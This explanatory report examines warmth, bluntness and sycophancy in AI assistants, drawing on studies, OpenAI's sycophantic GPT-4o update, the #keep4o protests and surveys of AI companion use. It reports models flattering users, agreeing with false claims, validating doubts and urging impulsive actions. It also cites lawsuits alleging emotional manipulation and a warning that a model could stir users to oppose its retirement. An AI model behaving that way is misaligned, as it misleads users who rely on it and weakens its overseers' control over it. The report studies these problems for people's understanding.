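# What users and the public want from AI assistants: warmth, bluntness and disagreement

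## What separates a warm assistant from one that only agrees?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write, study and look things up, and many also turn to them for advice, comfort or company. The companies that build them have to decide how an assistant should sound and what it should do when a user is wrong or about to make a mistake. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, pictured this choice as a dial with agreeableness at one end and exposure to other views at the other. Joshi argued that commercial pressure pushes the dial toward agreeableness because people like to see their beliefs confirmed and find it tiring to have them questioned.

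A single setting is probably not enough, because a company can set the manner of a reply separately from its content. Here, warmth means a friendly, caring manner, and bluntness means a plain manner without praise or comfort, whatever the reply's content. Challenge means disagreeing with users, correcting them or questioning their plans, which an assistant can do warmly or bluntly. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, so an assistant that agrees with a user who is right is not being sycophantic.

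*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers do not define "sycophancy" consistently. Some use it to mean agreeing with a false claim, others to mean praising excessively or failing to give corrective feedback.

### One plan, four replies

Suppose a user writes that they are going to quit their job next week to sell a product they have designed. The product has no customers yet. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

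| | Agrees with the plan | Challenges the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "How exciting! You've put so much of yourself into this, and you deserve work you love. Hand in your notice and go for it." | "I can tell how much this means to you. I'd keep the job a little longer, though, because nobody has bought the product yet. Shall we work out how to find your first ten customers?" |
| **Blunt** | "Yes, quit. You can't build a business in your spare time." | "Don't quit. You have no customers. Get ten people to pay first." |

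The two challenging replies give the same advice, and both agreeing replies have the same fault. That fault is easier to miss in the blunt agreeing reply because it doesn't sound like flattery. Whether agreeing is a fault depends on the user's situation. "Yes, quit" might be sound advice if the user had two hundred paying customers and a year's savings.

When a pollster asks whether people want a "nice" AI or an "honest" one, respondents may compare different things. One may picture a warm reply that agrees and a blunt one that challenges, which differ in both manner and content. Another may picture two replies with the same advice and choose the kinder wording. A question about manner alone doesn't show what content people want. In the AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?*, a UK government survey from March 2024, 48% of respondents were glad that AI systems were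 quite stiff and formal, and 22% preferred something more informal. Someone who is glad of the stiffness could still want a blunt reply that agrees or a blunt reply that challenges.

Praise is the hardest case to classify because it can be both warm and untrue. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) distinguished it from sympathy: "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges a feeling, while "That is a brilliant insight" judges the user's thinking. They counted praise as excessive when it exceeded what the contribution merited, given who made it, so praise for solving a simple sum could suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. On moral reasoning questions, which have no answer key to check the praise against, the figures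 were 53.9% and 41.9%.

Researchers routinely study an assistant's tone separately from whether it agrees with the user. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) compared four versions of a chatbot that discussed self-driving cars with 224 participants. Its tone was either complimentary or neutral, and it either shifted its opinion toward the participant's or kept a balanced view. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, all with identical instructions on tone. There is also some evidence of a separation inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement with false claims and praise of the user correspond to different patterns of internal activity, and that researchers could increase or decrease either one with little effect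 on the other.

### Does training for warmth bring sycophancy with it?

Even so, training a model to be warm may change it in other ways too. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher looked for the same pattern in five models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

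The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained the finished model further on new examples. The examples came from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer voice, with instructions not to change any facts. The instructions also called for "caring, personal language", reassurance, and a style suited to a trusted friend.

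The team then put questions with checkable answers to the original and the warm models. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

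Adding a sentence about the user changed the gap between the warm and original models' error rates. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, and admiration or deference toward the model narrowed it to 5.2 points. When the user stated a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London", to a question about the capital of France), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher, or 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the original model corrects the mistake while the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees.

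Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on a cold version of the same conversations that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, significantly so in 79% of conditions. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Asking for warmth in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) produced smaller and less consistent accuracy losses than training did.

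This is good evidence that one common method of making models warmer reduces their accuracy. It is weaker evidence that a friendly tone alone does so, because the method combined that tone with reassurance and "validating" feelings, which may have taught the models to agree more. The finding may also not apply to newer assistants, since all five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial systems may go through more sophisticated training.

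Shi, Mehreen and colleagues raised a more direct objection in October 2026, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. They also trained models on the original replies, with no change of tone, a comparison missing from the *Nature* paper. These models got worse too, often by more than the warm ones. On school-level maths problems, a DeepSeek model fell from 82% correct to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues concluded that much of the damage came from a mismatch between chatty training data and exam-like test questions.

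The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Size may explain part of the difference, since the cold comparison used much larger models and neither team tried unrewritten replies on a large one. Shi and colleagues also had little chance of seeing warmth affect sycophancy, because their starting models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. When they ran a second round of training on examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but the loss of honesty under pressure remained. Uniform warmth lowered scores on that test in all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama, and versions that learned to vary their tone by subject did better than the uniformly warm ones every time. The objection therefore weakens much of the case that warmth makes models forget facts, but leaves the concern about honesty largely unchanged.

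Other work from 2026 suggests that the link is real in some models and loose enough to break:

- *Persona.* In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which covers 13 small and mid-sized open models, giving a model an agreeable character raised sycophancy in some of them and had no effect, or the opposite one, in others.
- *Training.* The method in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) left four models warmer than they began and also safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge.
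- *Internal adjustment.* Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, intervened directly in the workings of Llama 2, an old and small model. Turning its sycophancy score down from 85% to about 50% dragged warmth down from 61.5% to 30%, even while they pushed warmth up, and a geometric correction recovered it only to 43%.

The most relevant test for the assistants of late 2026 is by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. They tested eight widely used models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and varied the system prompt rather than the training. A second AI played a user who kept pressing for a preferred answer, and a third gave each conversation separate scores for sycophancy and for whether the assistant properly acknowledged what the user had shared. In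 their running example, a team lead is angry about a missed deadline and wants to hear that a colleague missed it on purpose. A good reply recognises the frustration and still points out that a missed deadline does not prove intent.

Under an ordinary prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. Failures of acknowledgment were rare except in Grok. A prompt that put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic but also colder. Gemini's sycophancy failures dropped to 7%, while its failures of acknowledgment rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third prompt, tried on four models, asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in each model, to 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6-Astra, and made none of them colder.

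Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that third prompt against their own scoring rules and designed the scenarios to provoke failure, so the percentages probably do not apply to everyday use. Still, current models can produce the warm, challenging reply when asked for it in the right words, though under pressure they often fail to produce it otherwise. A crude instruction to be accurate tends to produce the blunt one.

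### Four kinds of evidence about what people want

Whether people want a warm reply that challenges them is a separate question. The evidence comes from protests, surveys of use and approval, stated preferences and revealed preferences.

Some users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. A protest like this can show that some users care a great deal and what they feel they have lost, but it cannot show how many others agree. Protests are subject to self-selection bias, because people choose whether to take part and contented users have little reason to post.

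Surveys of use and approval can show how common a practice is and whether the public accepts it, but not how respondents would want an assistant to answer them, since people may disapprove of something for others and do it themselves. To represent the public, a survey also needs a sample selected or weighted to match the whole population. The AI Security Institute, for example, kept 1,498 of the 1,583 UK adults it surveyed and weighted their answers by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade. It also showed half the sample each statement and the other half its opposite, because people tend to agree with whatever they read. These steps do not solve the problem of respondents having different replies in mind when they read the word "honest".

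Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. They can show which qualities people value in principle, but not how people will react when an assistant tells them not to quit their job. Revealed preferences are what people choose, rate highly or return to when they use a product, and they can show what pleases people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality. Such ratings cannot show whether the replies did people any good or whether they would stand by their choices later.

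## Why did ChatGPT users protest when GPT-4o was replaced?

Four months before users protested at losing GPT-4o, others complained that it flattered them. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model on 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT began to praise almost anything people told it. In its second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

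User ratings contributed to the failure twice, first during training. OpenAI updates ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This time OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

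OpenAI also relied on ratings when it decided whether to launch the new version. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities.

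The episode shows that a company can follow its users' ratings and still release a model that users object to within days. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the testers who liked the update and the users who complained about it may have been different people.

### GPT-5 arrives and GPT-4o comes back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, noted that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Many users praised GPT-5 as more capable, but others on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu called it "mechanical" and "rigid". One Xiaohongshu user wrote that they had cried for a whole day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through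 anxiety and depression.

According to Lin, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the resistance as a wish for a "yes man" in an interview on 8 August. But a few days later, Altman wrote on X that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work "was a mistake".

GPT-4o had already returned for paying subscribers over the weekend of 9–10 August, but they had to find it behind a "show legacy models" option, as Thurrott reported in *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. By 13 August every paying user could pick it from the main menu. OpenAI also promised plenty of notice before any future removal, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash*. Altman promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs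 restored for paid ChatGPT users*.

### Warmer settings, then retirement

A new dispute began in late September, when users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when a conversation became emotional. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October confirm that ChatGPT was redirecting messages with signs of acute distress to models that OpenAI thought would handle them better. Later in October, OpenAI changed its Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, to discourage language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

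While OpenAI grew warier of users' attachment to ChatGPT, it also made ChatGPT warmer. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a more conversational tone and new presets such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Efficient", as Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Simo explained in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". By January 2026 users could adjust warmth and emoji separately, though these controls affect ChatGPT's manner and not how readily it disagrees.

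On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation", and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. In OpenAI's view, its newer models now met those needs. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second revolt, partly over the replacement's colder personality, but OpenAI kept to its date. Business customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

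The campaign has outlasted several of the models that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, which it had made warmer in response to the protest, after only four months. Supporters of GPT-4o were still organising when GPT-6 reached ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described their efforts in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). On 28 February, thirty-odd people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with hundreds of paper cranes. The supporters' demands shrank over time, from bringing the model back to publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By July, a coalition was asking OpenAI to at least promise not to delete them.

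Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end too, on 14 January 2027. A new petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes the planned retirement of ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December 2026.

### What the first protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it against ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool, and 6% expressed both.

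The 13% covers people who felt validated and understood by GPT-4o as well as those who needed it for work, because Lai's codebook puts both under the same heading. Only 55 posts, fewer than 4%, received the code for productivity and automation, so complaints strictly about work were probably rarer than 13%. Another 59% of posts fitted none of the ten categories.

Lai then asked why private disappointment had turned into demands about rights. Lai used a program to search the posts for wording about lost choice and for language about rights, consent and having a say in decisions. This rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of those that didn't. Language of grief and betrayal did not differ significantly between the two groups, so Lai linked lost choice to rights claims in particular rather than to stronger feeling in general.

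Among posts with coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used rights language, but that is only 16 of 31 posts, so the percentage is uncertain. Another 41 posts said plainly that OpenAI had taken away a choice, without coercive wording. Only 14.6% of those used rights language, no higher than the rate among posts that barely mentioned choice or didn't mention it at all.

Lai describes these results as associations, although the paper's abstract calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst". The cautious description is right, because both measurements come from the same post and everyone in the sample had lost the same model in the same way, which left no comparison group of users who kept their choice. Someone already inclined to think about technology in terms of rights might well use the word "forced", and that outlook would then explain both the wording and the demand.

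The counting also has problems. Ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one wrote 79, so a few people's habits of speech could affect the result. The word search also missed most of the posts that human readers had marked as mentioning lost choice, so many of these ended up in the comparison group.

Nine days of English posts also don't represent users everywhere. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers the first 48 hours after the switch, found that Japanese- and English-language users reacted very differently. Some groups quickly expressed loss, while others responded with a mix of protest, irony and humour.

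### Four complaints under one hashtag

Users made at least four different complaints in the posts that Lai and Lin quote, and a company would need a different remedy for each. Even so, the protest is often cited as proof that people want warm AI.

| Complaint | In a user's words | What would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost warmth | "GPT-5 is smarter. But colder." | A friendlier GPT-5 |
| Lost creative or working quality | "so much more creative than GPT-5" | A new model that does the same tasks as well |
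| Lost choice | "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." | Keeping GPT-4o on the menu |
| Lack of notice | "without prior notice is a huge blow to business" | The same change, announced months ahead |

Of the users' complaints, only the loss of warmth is direct evidence of whether people prefer a warm or a blunt assistant. A user who liked GPT-5's plain manner could still have resented losing a way of working overnight. Platformer noticed the same mix of complaints on Reddit in the first days. Some users had lost a workflow or suspected that automatic switching sent their questions to cheaper models, while others felt bereft. Lin thought Altman and GPT-5's defenders attributed too much of the anger to emotional attachment, when many critics were complaining about performance and control.

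Users had more reason to complain about short notice in 2026, when OpenAI gave 15 days' warning of GPT-4o's final retirement. It had promised in August 2025 to give plenty of notice. It gave longer notice for two other models it retired later in 2026: 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

#Keep4o Community (2026), the dossier that campaigners sent to OpenAI in May 2026, reports an AI-assisted analysis of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 41,085 posts with a clear main theme, 44% focused on the company's power and its decisions about retiring models, and 38% on the model's value and what it was like to use. But when users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common was a trusted relationship, at 36%.

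The dossier is an appeal to OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it as a "Legacy Tier", and an emphasis on corporate accountability suits that purpose. It also dates the start of the movement to September 2025, a month after the posts that Lai collected. Still, its counts match the other accounts in showing that neither warmth nor attachment explains the whole protest.

### How many people did the protest speak for?

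When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts this at about 800,000 people, assuming 800 million users. The 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025 would make it 700,000. The number would be lower if OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people who opened ChatGPT on a given day.

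Far fewer than 800,000 people took part in the campaign. By 11 October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, about 3% of that number, and 量子位 notes that it began in April 2025, before OpenAI first removed the model. A separate petition for the model's weights had 472 signatures. The dossier claims more than a million posts, but the number of people posting was probably smaller, since accounts in Lai's sample wrote nearly four posts each on average.

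In their petition for GPT-4o's weights, protesters responded to the 0.1% figure by arguing that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to change back by hand, and that free users could not select it at all. This is a fair objection to how OpenAI used the figure, because usage shows preference only among people who had a choice. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o, and some of the other 98% would have stayed with GPT-5 simply because it was the default.

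Even after that correction, most people who could have gone back to GPT-4o on a given day did not. They may have found GPT-5.2 warm enough, never cared much about warmth, or never opened the menu. The usage figure doesn't show how much the remaining users cared, and the campaign's survey is of limited help. Among its 645 respondents, 95% of the people with health conditions or disabilities who had tried an alternative reported that other models could not replace GPT-4o. Self-selection probably inflates that figure. The dossier also compares GPT-4o's benefits to those of antidepressants, but a survey of self-reports cannot support that comparison.

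### A preference to respect, or a product of flattery?

Lin sided with the users, arguing that they were defending relationships that had become meaningful to them and that Altman's warnings about unhealthy reliance treated real feelings as a disorder. Lin quoted a neurodivergent Reddit user who valued "a space that adapts to your brain". On this view, the company has no special authority to overrule adults who find that a warm assistant helps them cope or think. Lai concluded from similar evidence that companies that cultivate companion-like characters should plan for how users' relationships with them end, for instance by offering archives or optional access to old models.

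The opposing view is that GPT-4o helped create the demand for itself. OpenAI had trained its models partly on what users rewarded, and had seen in April 2025 that this could make them sycophantic. Researchers have since linked training for warmth to more errors and more sycophancy, at least in some models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 also alleged serious harm, claiming that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users over long conversations.

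Both accounts could be true, even of the same person, because a sincere and useful bond can still depend partly on flattery. But the April episode does not show that the August protesters wanted to be flattered, because OpenAI had withdrawn that update more than three months earlier. However, OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the version it restored may also have had the problem.

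Users' complaints do not clearly show why they protested. One of Lai's posters accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands". Ignoring emotions is a problem of manner, but "making demands" could mean that GPT-5 challenged the user, which a friendlier tone would not have fixed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* disputes the belief that the newer models had lost empathy. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in tone, in readiness to agree and in how well it did particular jobs, so users could miss the old model for any of these reasons without being able to tell which.

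The release of GPT-5.1 was a partial test of whether a warmer model would satisfy the protesters. The new model restored some warmth, but the campaign continued without GPT-4o's return. In the first week, one user had written of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." At least some of the protesters wanted that particular assistant, so a warmer replacement would not have been enough for them.

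## Who uses AI for company, who trusts it, and does the public approve?

The users who grieved for GPT-4o chose to speak up, so we can't tell from their posts how common such attachments are. Pollsters have sampled the US population, and their estimates of AI use for company range from 4% of adults to 72% of teenagers. Age explains some of that range, but much of it comes from what each pollster counted as company.

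### Have most teenagers used an AI companion?

The 72% figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's use of media and campaigns on it. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the report in April and May 2025. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

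Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversations, with Character.AI and Replika, two apps built for that purpose, as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but homework helpers did not. A teenager who complained to ChatGPT about a bad day while using it for homework would have had to decide whether that counted.

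Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, thought the percentage was so high that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT. He still thought a lot of young people were using companions (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*).

A later survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center gives more reason for doubt. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025, and 64% said they used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so it is odd that a larger share had used a companion in the earlier survey. Some teenagers may have tried a companion and stopped, which would explain part of the gap, but confusion over what counts as a companion probably explains some of it too.

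McClain and colleagues asked teenagers about particular activities, without using the word "companion". Of those surveyed, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Black teenagers were more likely to have used them for emotional support or advice (21%) than Hispanic (13%) or White teenagers (8%).

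The two surveys agree on emotional support. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of all teenagers said they used companions for emotional or mental health support, 9% as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. A third chose at least one social purpose, a category that also included role-play and practising conversation. Among companion users, the most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%). The 72% is therefore a poor measure of how many teenagers rely on AI for company. The share who had used it for any social purpose in 2025 was probably nearer a third.

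### What teenagers think of their companions

Some of Common Sense Media's other percentages describe all the teenagers in the survey, and others describe only the 758 who had used a companion:

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Find companion conversations as satisfying as those with friends, or more so | 31% | All 1,060 teenagers |
| Trust companions' information or advice "quite a bit" or "completely" | 23% | All 1,060 teenagers |
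| Trust it "a little" or "not at all" | 50% | All 1,060 teenagers |
| Have chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation | 33% | 758 users |
| Have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | 758 users |
| Spend more time with friends than with companions | 80% | 758 users |
| Spend more time with companions than with friends | 6% | 758 users |

Among all teenagers, 10% found conversations with AI companions more satisfying than time with friends, 21% found them about as satisfying, and 67% found them less satisfying. These answers, like those on trust, include teenagers who had never used a companion and could only guess. The figures are easy to confuse with figures for companion users alone. Klein incorrectly wrote that about a third of companion users found the technology more satisfying.

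The third of users who had chosen AI over a person for something serious make up about 24% of all the teenagers surveyed, and roughly half of them had done so only once or twice. Most of those who had felt uncomfortable also said it had happened once or twice. Among teenagers aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted companions' advice at least "quite a bit", compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

Common Sense Media has a stake in how people read these results. When it released them in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), it announced that it was backing legislation to ban companions for minors, and a broad definition produces headlines that help such a campaign. However, an outside organisation, NORC, collected the data, and the report includes reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. NORC drew 719 of the teenagers from a panel that it recruits at random and the other 341 from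 a commercial opt-in panel. It weighted the results to adjust for the difference, which reduces self-selection bias but may not remove it.

Common Sense Media's next study, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), asked what children did with AI, as Pew had done. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of the 86% who used any form of AI, including the summaries above search results, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. Among users aged 9 to 12, 29% had discussed feelings or personal problems, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17.

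That 37% of users is about 32% of all the children, well above the 12% of teenagers who used AI for emotional support in Pew's survey six months earlier. Use may have grown, but the difference in wording probably explains more of the gap. "Personal problems" could include asking how to settle an argument with a friend. Common Sense Media asked how often children did each thing, so its total includes those who did it less than once a month. Only 13% of AI users discussed their feelings with it at least weekly.

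When asked whom they would turn to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. Of the children who used AI, 11% sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with it. Children who used AI more often were also lonelier, but Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI.

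### Is it 4% of adults or 27%?

Estimates for adults vary just as widely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots. Of those users, 20% sometimes used them for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship, or 10% and 4% of all adults. Both uses were more common among younger adults. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those aged 65 and over. Only 7% of adults under 30 used them for companionship.

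Three months later, Elon University in North Carolina classed 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, describe how the polling company YouGov found them. It asked a sample of 4,031 adults how often they used AI chatbots and which ways they had used AI in the past six months. The second question offered eleven answers:

- work or school, research, understanding news, practical advice and entertainment;
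- sharing thoughts and experiences, personal advice, loneliness, discussing feelings, role-play and romantic chat.

People qualified if they used chatbots at least a few times a year and chose an answer the pollsters counted as emotional or social. The 1,000 people who qualified make up 27% of the sample after weighting.

Entertainment is in the first group above, but it seems to have counted as companion use. Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* includes it in a description of the 27%, and 66% of the companion users had chosen it. The least frequent users' answers also suggest that it counted. The percentages of them who chose each of the six openly social answers add up to only 56%, so at least 44% must have qualified in some other way, probably through entertainment, which 76% had chosen. Someone who had only asked a chatbot to write a funny poem could therefore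 apparently be counted as a companion user. But these infrequent users were only 8% of the companion users, so their answers don't show how many people in the whole group qualified through entertainment alone.

Elon's figures for specific uses are close to Pew's. Rainie and Husser found that 32% of companion users, who were 27% of everyone screened, had discussed their feelings with AI, and 20% had used it because of loneliness. Those shares are about 9% and 5% of everyone screened. The nearest Pew figures are 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. The two polls found similar behaviour, and most of the gap between Pew's 4% and Elon's 27% comes from what each counted as companionship.

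Using the word "companion" in a survey question can be enough to raise the estimate. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of US adults said they had used an "AI companion app" at least once, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that only 3% of adults used Character.AI, one of the best-known such apps. Some of Verasight's respondents may have tried an app once and dropped it, and others were probably thinking of ChatGPT.

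### How many adults regard AI as a friend?

Rainie and Husser asked the companion users in their survey to describe their relationship with AI. Of these users, 45% said it was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. Another 38% said it was mostly a tool, though they sometimes had friendly conversations with it, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. Companion users were 27% of the adults surveyed, so that last group is about 4.6% of all adults surveyed (0.17 × 0.27), assuming that none of the other 73%, who were not asked, would have given the same answer.

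A different wording more than doubled the figure. When the same people saw the statement that their interactions with AI were "a kind of friendship", 42% agreed strongly or somewhat, which is about 11% of all the adults surveyed. Part of the rise probably reflects people's tendency to agree with survey statements. The first question also let respondents report friendly conversations without calling AI a friend. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people have a settled sense of friendship with AI.

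Among companion users, 38% agreed that they would feel "a personal loss" if they could no longer interact with AI, and 44% disagreed. Among those who used chatbots daily, 58% agreed. This is weaker evidence of attachment than it sounds, because the question was about losing AI altogether, and people can regret losing a useful tool. Nearly three-quarters of companion users had used AI for research. By contrast, the GPT-4o protesters who mourned a companion still had ChatGPT but missed one particular model.

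Trust was also high among companion users, with 47% trusting AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot, 37% somewhat, and 16% a little or not at all. The comparable figure for teenagers was 23%, but that included teenagers who had never used a companion, so the difference doesn't show that adults are more trusting. Trust rose with use, from 11% of those who used chatbots a few times a year to 66% of daily users. People may come to trust AI by using it, or may use it more because they already trust it.

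When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% of companion users chose friends or family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both similarly. Among those the pollsters rated least sociable, 23% preferred AI, compared with 4% of the most sociable.

### Why do people disapprove of something so many of them do?

Americans are more likely to think that chatbots hurt lonely people than help them. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. When asked about people who use chatbots for support with loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt them, 19% said more to help, 14% said neither, and 27% were not sure. For depression, 36% said more to hurt and 17% more to help, and for stress, 29% said more to hurt and 22% more to help. But Asian Americans were more likely to say that chatbots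 help with loneliness (37%) than that they hurt (25%).

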